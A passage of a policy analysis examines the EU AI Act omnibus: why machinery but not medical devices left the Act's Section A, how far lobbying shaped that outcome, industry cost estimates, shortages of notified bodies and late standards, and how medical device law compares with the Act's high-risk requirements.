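- Late standards affected every product in Section A. They explain why lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, but a delay would have solved that problem without moving any product law.
- The EU's competitiveness agenda goes back to a September 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, who singled out the AI Act as a target for deregulation. Industry groups relied on it heavily. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) opens with Draghi's estimate that the EU needs €750–800 billion of extra investment a year.
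- The majority in the Parliament was more sympathetic to business than before. But the Parliament voted to move both product laws, so its majority can't explain why only one moved.

These conditions help explain why lawmakers reopened an Act that was less than two years old. They also make it harder to attribute that decision to lobbying, because an industry that asks for deregulation when politicians already want it will look influential whether or not it is.

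DIGITALEUROPE's experience suggests that the quality of the lobbying was not decisive either. In *AI Act delay is not enough* (February 2026), the association argued on behalf of machinery makers, medical technology firms and industrial software developers together. It used the same arguments and contacts for all three, but won on machinery and lost on medical devices.

The clearest difference was in the Council, where the German government pressed for an exemption for machinery. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reports that Germany led that push and that Siemens executives were alongside Chancellor Merz when he called for the exemption at the Hannover trade fair. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) says the exclusion followed calls from Siemens and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML.

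Machinery may also have been the smaller concession for governments that wanted to keep the Act intact, because much less of the AI in machinery than in medical devices was likely to be high-risk. The pending device bill may have mattered too, but there is no public record of negotiators giving either reason.

### Did Germany act for itself or for Siemens?

Germany's government would have reason to protect the country's large engineering industry even without lobbying. But governments often learn what an industry needs from the industry itself, so the effect of lobbying is hard to separate from that of the government's own interests.

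Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl give an example from data protection law. In August 2025 Google asked the German government to support letting companies refuse requests for personal data when answering them would take disproportionate effort. Germany then argued in a position paper for limits on such requests, and the Commission proposed some. Company demands can evidently reach the Commission through a national government. No comparable documents are public for machinery.

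Germany sent the other governments a position paper on the omnibus in October 2025, before the Commission had published its proposal. Its drafting suggestions in February 2026 still left machinery in Section A, although it described its comments as preliminary. By April the chancellor was campaigning for an exemption. Germany's interest in its engineering industry had not changed in those two months, so something else must explain the stronger demand. Companies may have pressed for it, or the Parliament's vote in March may have prompted it by making it realistic to move machinery out of Section A, which had seemed unlikely before.

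On balance, machinery would probably have stayed in Section A if the industry had not asked to have it moved. Nothing in the law's structure required the move, the Commission had not proposed it, and lawmakers did not move lifts or pressure equipment. But asking was not enough on its own, because Orgalim had requested the transfer of every Section A law, including those two, and only the transfer of machinery, which had strong support from a large member state, succeeded.

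There is less evidence that the industry shaped the form of the result. VDMA wanted a simple transfer and had not asked for the duty and deadline that lawmakers gave the Commission. The mechanism for the other eleven laws is closer to what Germany and Spain suggested in the Council than to any industry paper.

The new definition of "safety component" is closer to what companies wanted. In 2025, BVMed argued that a part should count as a safety component only if it has a direct safety function, such as an emergency stop in a surgical robot, and that the harm its failure could cause should not be enough by itself. Lawmakers tied the safety function more closely to the part's intended purpose but kept the test based on failure, so BVMed got about half of what it asked for.

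Industry could have more influence over the requirements that the Commission has yet to write. Weeks after the May deal, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens' supervisory board, as its unpaid special envoy for industrial AI until March 2027. The appointment came too late to have affected the deal, but it overlaps with the period when the Commission has to prepare AI requirements for machinery. The Commission says it checked for conflicts of interest, but Borak (2026) reported in *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* that it has declined to release the documents, citing privacy.

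### Businesses on the other side

Some business lobbying opposed the sectoral route. The association of the German TÜV companies, which sell conformity assessments, has campaigned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act. Its best-documented warnings came months after the May deal, so they can't be the reason negotiators left medical devices in the Act.

The TÜV campaign still affects how to read the register and meeting data, because a count of "business" meetings groups testing companies with manufacturers even when they want opposite things.

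### Sector exemptions in Colorado

Colorado's AI law, Senate Bill 24-205 of May 2024, shows that lawmakers also exempt sectors when they have no Old Approach or New Legislative Framework to work around. The law aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and insurance. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to revise it, so this comparison uses the exemptions in the 2024 text.

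That text treats three regulated industries differently from other companies:

- Insurers count as complying if they are subject to the state's existing insurance rules on algorithms and consumer data.
- Banks and credit unions count as complying if a regulator examines them under rules on high-risk AI that are substantially equivalent to the law or stricter. Those rules must at least require regular audits for discrimination.
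- Health organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt for AI recommendations that a clinician has to act on, provided the recommendations are not considered high-risk.

Colorado's exemption for banks works much like the EU's new Article 2(13), since both depend on whether the sector's own rules give equivalent protection. Its exemption for insurers is closer to Section B, but Colorado already had rules on insurers' use of algorithms when it granted the exemption. The EU exempted cars and machinery first and left the AI requirements for later.

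Colorado's example weakens the argument that the EU's exemptions result only from its unusual legal history. It doesn't show that lobbying caused them, because industries that have had their own regulator for decades usually also have well-organised associations. Legislators may defer to the regulator, respond to the association, or do both, and the resulting exemption can look the same.

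## The case for regulating AI through each sector's own law

Manufacturers benefit from the sectoral route, but their arguments for it may still be sound. They say that assessors can't judge an AI system's risk apart from the product it is part of, and that the specialists who already assess heart monitors or robots know the hazards best. They also say that applying the AI Act on top of product law adds cost without making products safer. This last claim depends on how much existing work the Act duplicates, which the industry's best-known cost figure does not measure.

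### Judging the AI together with the device

MedTech Europe supports the first argument with two of its members' products. One is pathology software. Device law already requires its maker to show that the results are clinically valid and to manage the software's safety throughout its life. The association says a separate procedure for the AI would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". The other is a continuous glucose monitor, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar. The association says the risk to the patient in this case is "inseparable from the device".

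Suppose the monitor's readings are off by 10% on average. The danger depends on when the errors occur and what happens next. A reading that is too high at night could keep the alarm from sounding during a dangerous drop in blood sugar. If the monitor also controls an insulin pump, the pump might deliver insulin that the wearer doesn't need. An assessor who looked only at the algorithm's average accuracy would miss both problems. Similarly, a camera that recognises people three metres away detects them too late if it is mounted on a forklift that needs four metres to stop.

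This is a good argument for having specialists assess the AI, but the AI Act already gives them that job for Section A products. The argument favours the sectoral route only if the requirements, and not just the assessors, need to differ between sectors.

MedTech Europe also wanted the sectoral route to go further than the Commission's device bill. It asked for the first annex of the device laws to include specific AI requirements that explicitly reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and have clear application dates. Under the bill, the Commission could decide that no such requirements were needed. MedTech Europe called the worry about a gap between the two regimes "legitimate" and said it had the same concern.

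DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (June 2025) asked the Commission to add AI requirements to sector laws "when necessary". By April 2026 the association was promising more. Its *Q&A* (2026), a reply to critics of the plan to merge Sections A and B, said that "all high-risk obligations remain, only the procedural channel changes". Companies would then save money only on duplicated work, whereas under the 2025 proposal they might also save because some requirements never reached their product law.

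In both papers DIGITALEUROPE wanted to stop sector rules from going beyond the AI Act. It argued that this limit would prevent excessive obligations and keep one definition of the state of the art across sectors. But the limit fits poorly with the argument that specialists know the hazards best, because they may find some that call for stricter rules than the Act's.

DIGITALEUROPE also cites cars and aircraft, which are already in Section B, as a precedent. It says nobody claims that their AI is regulated inconsistently with the rest of the Act. This is weak evidence so far, because the Commission has no deadline for adding AI requirements to vehicle law.

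### What merged procedures still duplicate

The main reply to the complaint about double regulation is that the Act already lets manufacturers of Section A products combine the two sets of checks. DIGITALEUROPE's Q&A contradicts itself on this point. One answer says that manufacturers must run two assessment procedures that "cannot be merged into one". A later answer correctly says that under Article 43(3) the manufacturer follows the sector's procedure and the AI requirements become part of it. ZVEI's *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), a similar paper from the German electrical and digital industry association, contains the same contradiction.

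The better argument is that requirements can still overlap after procedures are merged. DIGITALEUROPE points out that Article 43(3) brings the AI requirements into the sector's assessment in full, even where the sector's law already covers the same subjects. Its examples are risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale for medical devices, and risk assessment and reliability for machinery.

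This kind of overlap need not be expensive. If one risk management process satisfies both laws, the manufacturer mainly has to show which parts of its file meet which requirement. Compliance costs more when the laws use different concepts for the same thing, and DIGITALEUROPE gives two examples from medical devices.

The first concerns updates. Under the AI Act, a change to a system after sale is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. Under device law, the test is whether a change is "significant". Suppose the maker of the mammogram software retrains it on images from a new scanner. If the company described such retraining in its original assessment, it may not be a substantial modification under the AI Act but might still be significant under device law. The company would have to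 analyse each major update twice and could get two different answers.

The second example is less convincing. DIGITALEUROPE says manufacturers can't comply with both laws, because the AI Act requires them to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", while device law accepts risks that the clinical benefit justifies. But Article 9 of the AI Act also allows risks to remain if the provider judges them acceptable, and device law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The wording differs, and a cautious company would want legal advice on it, but the two laws don't contradict each other in the way DIGITALEUROPE suggests.

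With merged procedures, the overlap mostly leaves manufacturers to reconcile two sets of definitions. Checking whether training data are representative and assessing risks to fundamental rights are largely new work for them, and they would still have to do it under the sectoral route if lawmakers carried the requirements over. The Commission could also remove some of the overlap without moving any product law, by using its new power under Article 2(13) to limit duties that a sector's law already covers.

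### Where the €600,000 figure comes from

DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that the machinery deal saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in its first year goes back to a set of interviews. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, in fields from medical technology to defence. Some of them said what they expected to spend on complying with the AI Act:

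- about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of management's time;
- more than €200,000 on certification, according to one medical technology company;
- €200,000 to €300,000 a year, according to companies in legal technology.

Kilian and colleagues summarise the cost as €100,000 to €300,000 a year. The higher figure comes from adding the separate answers. In a note to her article of 13 March 2026, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the director general of DIGITALEUROPE, adds €300,000 for annual operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel.

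This total doesn't describe any company in the study. The €300,000 is the top of the range for legal technology, and it may already include staff costs, in which case the total counts them twice. Legal software normally isn't covered by any product safety law in Annex I, so its makers don't face duplicate requirements under a second law.

A day earlier, DIGITALEUROPE and other associations had broken down the same total differently in a joint letter, into staff, certification and 10–20% of management's time. Staff and certification come to about €300,000, so the management time would have to be worth another €300,000. Management would then cost the company €1.5 million to €3 million a year, which is unlikely in a firm of 50 people, the size DIGITALEUROPE uses as its example.

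DIGITALEUROPE also changed how it described the figure. In March, it presented the figure as the initial cost of complying with the AI Act. In May, after the deal on machinery, it called the same amount "duplicative" and said the deal would eliminate it. Kilian and colleagues give no separate figure for work that product law already required, so their study can't support that claim.

One limit of the interviews is that the companies were estimating the cost of unfinished standards. Kilian also runs an AI testing company, CertifAI, and is on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel works for CertifAI too, and Jäck works for the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst. A testing company could gain from strict certification rules and an association of AI companies from looser ones, so it is hard to say which way these interests might have affected the results.

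DIGITALEUROPE's estimate for the whole economy is €31 billion over five years, covering 2.2 million manufacturers, or about €14,000 each. If each affected company paid €600,000 in the first year and €150,000 in each of the next four, as DIGITALEUROPE's example implies, about 26,000 companies would be affected, just over 1% of manufacturers. That share is conceivable, but the estimate has the same problems as the €600,000 figure. It is also hard to reconcile with another DIGITALEUROPE estimate in Bonefeld-Dahl's article, which puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, or €16.5 billion over five years.

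### Other estimates of the cost

The Commission's cost estimates vary almost as widely. DIGITALEUROPE's joint letter cites the Commission's original analysis, which estimated that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk AI system would face costs of up to €319,000, plus up to €150,000 a year afterwards. ZVEI also cites the €319,000, but adds that the Commission expects only €23,850 to €40,400 per product if the company can reuse what it already has, such as a risk management system.

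The gap probably comes mostly from the cost of setting up a quality management system, which people already disagreed about in 2021. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, included this cost in its estimate and put it at hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had such a system, so counting it would be "misleading". Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament who thought the Commission had underestimated the costs, quoted the Commission's own supporting study, which warned that smaller companies were less likely to have a quality system and that the one-off expense might deter new entrants.

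Both sides had a point about companies in general, but the lower figure fits medical device makers better because device law requires them to have a quality management system. Machine builders vary more, since most can assess their own products and the law doesn't always require them to have a formal system.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules might affect AI markets elsewhere, reports that the Commission's impact assessment put the extra cost at 6–10% of investment in high-risk AI. The study supporting that assessment put it as high as 17% of development costs. Both figures include the cost of meeting the requirements and of proving compliance.

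| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, as cited by DIGITALEUROPE | Up to €319,000 at first, then up to €150,000 a year | A small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk AI system |
| Commission, as cited by ZVEI | €23,850–40,400 | One high-risk product whose maker can reuse existing systems |
| Commission, as cited in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* | 6–10% of investment | Meeting the requirements and proving it |
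| Supporting study, as cited in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* | Up to 17% of development costs | Meeting the requirements and proving it |
| Kilian and colleagues | €100,000–300,000 a year | What interviewed companies expected to spend |
| Bonefeld-Dahl | Up to €600,000 at first | Answers from different companies in that study, added together |

None of these estimates isolates the cost of duplication. The range of €23,850 to €40,400 comes closest because it assumes that the company already has systems it can build on, but it also includes new work. If the Commission's estimate is about right, the sectoral route would save an established manufacturer only part of that amount per product, unless that route also dropped requirements.

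ZVEI thinks the real costs are higher, and it makes the fair point that industrial AI systems usually sell in much smaller numbers than consumer products. A cost of €40,400 adds about €800 to the price of each machine if the company sells 50, but less than €1 if it sells 50,000. For a specialised machine builder, even the low estimate could be enough to make an AI function not worth developing.

Answering for the Commission in *Parliamentary question*, Virkkunen defended the overall burden on different grounds, saying that the Act places most of its requirements on only a small number of systems. That is true of AI as a whole, but it does not help a company whose main product is one of those systems, as is often the case in medical software.

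The interviews by Kilian and colleagues suggest that companies in regulated sectors are better prepared than others. Larger healthcare organisations were already drawing on their experience with medical device law, and one healthcare company found the transition easier than it thought firms new to regulation would. This weakens the claim that companies under product law suffer most from the Act, although start-ups in those sectors still struggled. One healthcare company also said that its imaging tools clearly fell under medical device law, but that adding language processing made its obligations less clear.

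### Too few assessors

Even if merged procedures removed all the duplicated paperwork, manufacturers would still need a notified body that is allowed to check the AI requirements.

The most common estimate of how many medical device notified bodies will be designated under the AI Act comes from their association, TEAM-NB, which expected about 20 of 44 to apply. DIGITALEUROPE cited this number in June 2025 and again in April 2026, both times from the same Politico article. The number is therefore at least a year and a half old, and it covers only intentions to apply. It also does not show how much work those 20 bodies could take on. In March 2026, BVMed wrote that bodies authorised under the AI Act were still not available.

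A count of designated bodies would also be of limited use, because under a new annex to the Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, each designation covers only certain types of AI system. A manufacturer needs a body designated for both its kind of product and its kind of AI.

Part of the delay comes from governments. Some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. The Commission acknowledged such delays in its omnibus proposal of November 2025 and said they could jeopardise the start of key provisions.

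Device makers fear a repeat of the delays and higher costs they associate with the Medical Devices Regulation. DIGITALEUROPE says that certification times "doubled" from 9–12 months to 12–24 months when that regulation replaced the older directives, and that costs rose by 260%. It gives no source for either number, and only the upper end of the range doubled. The comparison is also limited because the Medical Devices Regulation replaced the whole legal basis for selling devices, including the rules on clinical evidence, while the AI Act adds requirements for one part of some devices. But the experience shows that a shortage of assessors can delay products whose makers have met every legal requirement.

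The sectoral route would ease this bottleneck somewhat, because notified bodies that don't plan to seek an AI Act designation could continue to assess devices with AI. However, the device bill would still require them to meet some of the AI Act's competence requirements, and the transfer would not give them staff who understand machine learning. MedTech Europe admits that the necessary skills are "not uniformly present" among notified bodies and wants investment and AI-specific criteria for designating them. Many of the same bodies might fail to meet strict criteria under either law. Relaxing the criteria could allow more bodies to assess AI, but some might do it badly.

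### Late standards

The Commission originally wanted harmonised standards for the AI Act by April 2025 and then planned to extend the deadline to August. Kilian and colleagues found in early 2025 that the standards bodies expected to vote on several central documents much later, in June 2026 for data quality, July for quality management and September for risk management. After a vote, the Commission still has to check each standard and publish a reference to it, which can take several months.

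More than 300 experts from over 20 countries are working on about 35 standards. They can't simply adopt existing international ones. The international standard on AI risk management, for example, covers risks to an organisation, whereas the AI Act covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, also give technical reasons, such as AI systems' partly random behaviour and dependence on data.

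A manufacturer can comply without harmonised standards, but it loses the presumption of conformity and might have to pay for expert opinions to show that it meets the law. Most companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed also said that putting a single standard into practice typically took 12 months.

Until the standards exist, makers of products such as toys also cannot use the self-assessment option if the product contains high-risk AI. DIGITALEUROPE is right that this forces some companies to get an outside assessment because of a delay they did not cause. Losing the option matters much less for medical AI, most of which needs a notified body anyway.

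Yet in June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to delete one of the remedies, the Commission's power to write substitute specifications, arguing that it might discourage companies from investing in the standards process. Without that power, manufacturers waiting for standards would have had fewer ways to assess their own products.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli thinks the debate blames standards too much. She points out that standards are voluntary, whereas the Act can't work without national authorities to enforce it, and many governments had not finished setting these up. Like the late standards, the unfinished authorities are a reason to delay the duties, not to move them to another law.

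Industry argues that the sectoral route would produce better standards. DIGITALEUROPE expects that once the Commission has added AI requirements to a product law, the sector's own technical committees could adapt the general AI standards to their products. Precedents include an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles and a British standard for validating AI in healthcare. But Kilian and colleagues found that most sectors had no established AI standards of their own.

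DIGITALEUROPE also says any extra time beyond the delays already planned would be "negligible". This is doubtful. Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months from the Commission's request for a standard to its completion. The sector committees would also depend on the general standards, which are already late. The sectoral route may produce standards that fit each product better, but manufacturers would probably wait longer for them.

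### Are the duties excessive under either law?

Some critics object to the high-risk duties themselves, whichever law contains them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amending regulation mostly changed the dates. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack it at the new deadline.

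Raposo mainly criticises the Act's design, arguing that standards meant for fields as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education may work in one and be "close to meaningless" in another. She accepts that letting one notified body check compliance with both the Act and sector law could simplify the process considerably, but only if enough qualified bodies exist. She also rejects the idea that complicated rules protect fundamental rights better. She writes that only companies with enough lawyers, money and time can cope with uncertainty. Interviews by Kilian and colleagues support this point, since start-ups and smaller companies reported the most difficulty.

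She takes a similar view of regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision. A company that takes part in good faith is protected from administrative fines but gets little else in return for the scrutiny, and it is still liable for any harm it causes. She praises the new ban on "nudifier" apps because lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it.

Raposo's point about standards favours sector-specific rules, but the rest of her argument does not depend on which law contains the duties. She makes a stronger case that the duties are hard to apply than that they are excessive. To show that they are excessive, she would have to compare what they cost with the harm they prevent, and nobody has good data for that comparison because the duties are not yet in force.

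Bonefeld-Dahl says there is "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight" of AI in machines, medical devices and radio equipment, and that these sectors have had no "red flags" so far, but she cites no incident data. Machinery manufacturers have only begun to use AI for safety functions, so a lack of known accidents is weak evidence of how safe those functions will be.

Bonefeld-Dahl's best example is a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals triggered the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act required, including extra documentation, evidence on bias, and monitoring. She does not name the company, so it is hard to check how much the Act contributed to the decision. Her list of requirements also includes a data protection impact assessment,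 which comes from EU data protection law and would apply whatever happened to the AI Act.

The example also shows why someone might want strict rules. A light barrier stops the machine when anything crosses it. The camera has to distinguish people from other objects, and if it misses someone, the machine keeps running while they are inside. As with the forklift, the manufacturer should have good evidence that the camera recognises everyone it might encounter. The Act's data and accuracy requirements are largely meant to ensure this, although this doesn't mean that every document on Bonefeld-Dahl's list is necessary.

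Others think the problem starts in product law. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supports moving medical devices to Section B, but it also says that Rule 11 of the device law often puts even low-risk software in too high a class. If Bitkom is right, correcting that rule could spare such software the AI Act's high-risk duties without moving any devices to Section B.

Regulating AI through sectoral law would satisfy people who think the AI Act's duties are excessive only if it reduced those duties. MedTech Europe and DIGITALEUROPE have assured lawmakers that it would not reduce them. If they are right, companies would save the cost of reconciling two laws but still pay for most of the duties that critics consider excessive.

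## The case for one set of AI rules across products

AI systems tend to fail in similar ways whatever product they are part of. Mammogram software and a forklift's camera can both fail for people who were rare in their training data. Either manufacturer could find the fault by comparing its training data with the people its product will encounter. Supporters of horizontal rules conclude that one law should require every manufacturer to make this comparison.

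Other faults recur across products. A small change in the input, such as a new scanner or dimmer lighting, can cause a large change in the output. A system's accuracy can drift after sale as its surroundings change. People may stop checking a system that is nearly always right, whether they are radiologists or forklift drivers.

One law would also have practical advantages. With horizontal rules, a company that sells the same person-detection software to makers of lifts, toys and machines can prepare one set of evidence for all of them, whereas under the sectoral route each customer might need something different. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for the Parliament, made a similar point in April 2026 when he warned against splitting the Act into twelve regimes.

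But the same fault can need different remedies in different products. The AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can intervene. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on the overlap with device law advises against allowing this during critical parts of highly autonomous surgery if an interruption would put the patient at risk. A stop button makes a forklift safer, but using one during surgery could injure the patient. One law can require human oversight, but people who know the product have to decide what form it takes, as the Act already allows for Section A products.

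The Act's rules are also less uniform than their supporters suggest. Diagnostic software that a hospital develops for its own use normally doesn't need an outside assessment, so it is not high-risk, even if a company selling the same model would have to meet all the high-risk duties. If the same fault deserves the same rule, this difference is objectionable too.

### Unions, consumer groups and health campaigners

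*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out the position of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because there is no record.

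One objection to removing machinery from the main rules is that it leaves such safeguards uncertain. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards only explain how to meet a legal requirement and can't create one. They are right, because the presumption of conformity covers only requirements already in the law.

Their example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because machinery law already requires some AI safety software to record its decisions. The AI Act's own duties for products begin in August 2028, the same date they complain workers must wait for, so the move will make workers wait longer only if the Commission misses its deadline. The greater risk is that the Commission carries over only some of the requirements.

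The consumer organisation BEUC shares this concern. Its director general, Agustin Reyna, said the May deal created "dangerous loopholes and confusion" for businesses and consumers (Bracy, *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*).

In a paper published by Health Action International, the academics van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu argued against moving medical devices. They emphasised the duties that hospitals would lose, because many risks arise only when staff use a device.

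The three also wanted safeguards to apply immediately. Keeping devices in Section A could not have achieved that, because by late March both the Council and the Parliament supported postponing the high-risk duties.

### The TÜV AI.Lab review

The TÜV companies based their case on a review of the twelve product laws then in Section A. Their joint venture, TÜV AI.Lab, published the review in March 2026 as *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits*. According to TÜV AI.Lab, the Parliament's plan to empty Section A relied on the assumption that these laws already contained adequate requirements for AI.

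The reviewers first checked each law for any AI requirements, including provisions on related concepts such as self-evolving or autonomous systems. They then considered how far each law addressed risks specific to AI, such as biased data, new kinds of cyberattack and users' blind trust in a system.

| Product law | What TÜV AI.Lab found |
|---|---|
| Medical devices; in vitro diagnostics | General software requirements, nothing specific to AI |
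| Radio equipment | Covers software as part of the equipment, nothing specific to AI |
| Toys; recreational craft; lifts; explosive atmospheres; pressure equipment; cableways; personal protective equipment; gas appliances | No mention of AI or software |
| Machinery | Some requirements for self-evolving behaviour and autonomous mobile machines |

TÜV AI.Lab counted eleven laws with no AI-specific requirements and one with partial requirements. It thought the machinery provisions did not cover the most common cases, such as models that stop learning before sale. That conclusion depends on the narrower reading of "self-evolving", which excludes such models.

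The review contains at least one mistake. The directive on equipment for explosive atmospheres does mention software, and requires designers to take special account of risks from faults in the program. The provision is not specific to AI, so the count doesn't change, but the provision shows how an older law can cover a technology in general terms.

The toy rules are the best evidence for TÜV AI.Lab's position. A new toy regulation, which replaces the current directive in August 2030, has no AI requirements of its own. According to its preamble, toys containing AI must comply with the AI Act. Lawmakers evidently left AI requirements out because they expected the AI Act to cover them. If they had then moved toys to Section B, neither law would have imposed AI requirements directly on toymakers.

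TÜV AI.Lab also predicted that if lawmakers started filling such gaps immediately after the omnibus, they would finish amending the product laws in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The new requirements would then apply from the early to mid-2030s, and technical standards could take longer. It called this a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years in the best case. In the worst case, there would be no AI requirements at all, because the Parliament's text did not oblige anyone to write them.

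Part of that vacuum would have existed anyway, because the AI Act's duties for products now begin only in August 2028. Five to ten years from March 2026 is 2031 to 2036, so moving the laws would add roughly two and a half to seven and a half years of delay. The forecast also didn't account for the deal on machinery, which set a deadline and let the Commission act without a full legislative procedure. The worst case is still possible for medical devices, since the Commission's pending bill contains neither a deadline nor a duty to act.

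TÜV AI.Lab, which five TÜV companies founded in 2023, develops measurable criteria and test methods for AI. It has a commercial interest in horizontal rules because its methods are worth more if the same requirements apply to many products. Its reading of the laws is easy to check against the texts, but its forecast rests on its own judgement and deserves more caution.

General safety duties cover AI without naming it. A lift must not crush passengers in its doors, for example, whether a neural network or a simple switch controls them. The main problem with TÜV AI.Lab's review is that it concludes from the absence of AI provisions that AI in these products would be "not regulated at all" after a move to Section B. General duties do not, however, specify what the manufacturer or the assessor should look for, such as gaps in the training data. Finding out how much difference this makes requires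 comparing the requirements themselves.

### Medical device law against Articles 9 to 15

Medical device law is a hard test of the argument for one set of AI rules across products because it has detailed rules on software. The table compares medical device law with the AI Act's main requirements, based mostly on guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group.

| AI Act | What device law already requires | What the AI Act adds |
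|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | A continuous process throughout the device's life | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Article 10: data | Sound clinical data that represent the intended patients | Rules for the data used to train, tune and test the model, including checks for bias |
| Article 11: documentation | Description of the software, its architecture and its testing | Details of data, design choices and computing resources |
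| Article 12: logging | An identifier to trace each device through the supply chain | Automatic records of what the system does in use |
| Article 13: transparency | Instructions on purpose, performance, limits and risks | A design that lets users interpret the output |
| Article 14: human oversight | Reduction of errors by users, taking account of their knowledge and training | Specific means for people to monitor, override or stop the system |
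| Article 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Clinical evaluation, reliable performance and IT security | Protection against AI-specific attacks, such as tampering with training data |

The two laws overlap most on risk management and documentation and differ most on data. Device law requires evidence that the finished device works for its intended patients, while Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the model's training data. A large and varied clinical study should reveal most faults in that data, but a study with only a few older women, or only one make of scanner, may not.

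The industry has acknowledged this difference. While the AI Act was still a proposal, COCIR's *Impact of proposed AIA on patients, clinicians, and medical device industry* argued that device law already contained the "necessary foundations" for safe AI. But it accepted that the proposal "fills a gap on data and data governance", even though COCIR's members had good reason to play down such gaps.

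The AI Act also adds requirements for human oversight. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, finds no specific oversight requirement in the Medical Devices Regulation. A general rule on safety mechanisms might imply that users can override the software, but it doesn't define anyone's oversight duties. Under the AI Act, users would need a way to reject the software's result and send the scan to a radiologist, for example when the image is poor.

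Logging matters mainly after something goes wrong. Under device law, investigators can find out which hospital has the software and which version it bought. The AI Act's logs should also help them see what the software did with a particular scan.

The difference is smaller on cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, 2022) argued that the AI Act proposal addressed cybersecurity explicitly, while device law mostly left it to guidance. Device law mentions information security and protection against unauthorised access, but not attacks that corrupt a model through its training data. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* suggests that the cybersecurity requirements in the Commission's pending device bill would implicitly cover some of the AI Act's concerns about manipulation.

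Device law is stricter than the AI Act on whether a product helps patients. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and testing against metrics chosen in advance, but not a clinical evaluation. A program could measure a heart chamber accurately without improving anyone's treatment. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to managing such products over their lifetime, describes the AI Act's significance for medical AI as "often operational" rather than a matter of clinical evaluation.

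Both laws require manufacturers to monitor products after sale, so device law already covers drift to some extent. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the main change is that manufacturers must look for interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Hospitals must also monitor the system and tell the manufacturer about problems.

The group's guidance partly addresses the industry's complaint about updates. A manufacturer can describe planned changes to a system that keeps learning and have them assessed before sale. The group advises that these changes then need no new assessment under either law. A court could disagree, since this is only guidance, but it suggests that authorities can reconcile some of the definitions without moving devices to Section B.

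### Missing rules or missing guidance?

*Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* lists several gaps in how the Medical Devices Regulation deals with AI, only some of which are missing legal duties. The regulation doesn't require explainable decisions. There are also no standard metrics for comparing AI devices, and manufacturers lack specific guidance on testing a model with independent data from outside the original development setting.

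Only the first of these clearly concerns what the law requires. The others need better guidance and standards, and the AI Act's own standards are late. Keeping devices in Section A would not by itself give manufacturers an agreed way to test a cancer detector on scans from another hospital.

*Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 academic studies and found support for parts of both cases. Most guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group doesn't mention AI, and some companies use American guidance to work through European procedures. But 62 of the 70 studies described problems with the regulatory framework, and overlap between the device laws and the AI Act was one of them. The review did not measure how often these problems caused harm or delay.

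The AI Act also doesn't guarantee an independent check of every product. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body examines the technical files of representative products before it issues a certificate, and the Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that this sampling also applies to AI. A company with several similar programs must make all of them comply, but it might sell one whose training data no outside assessor has reviewed.

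### What happened to AI devices already on sale

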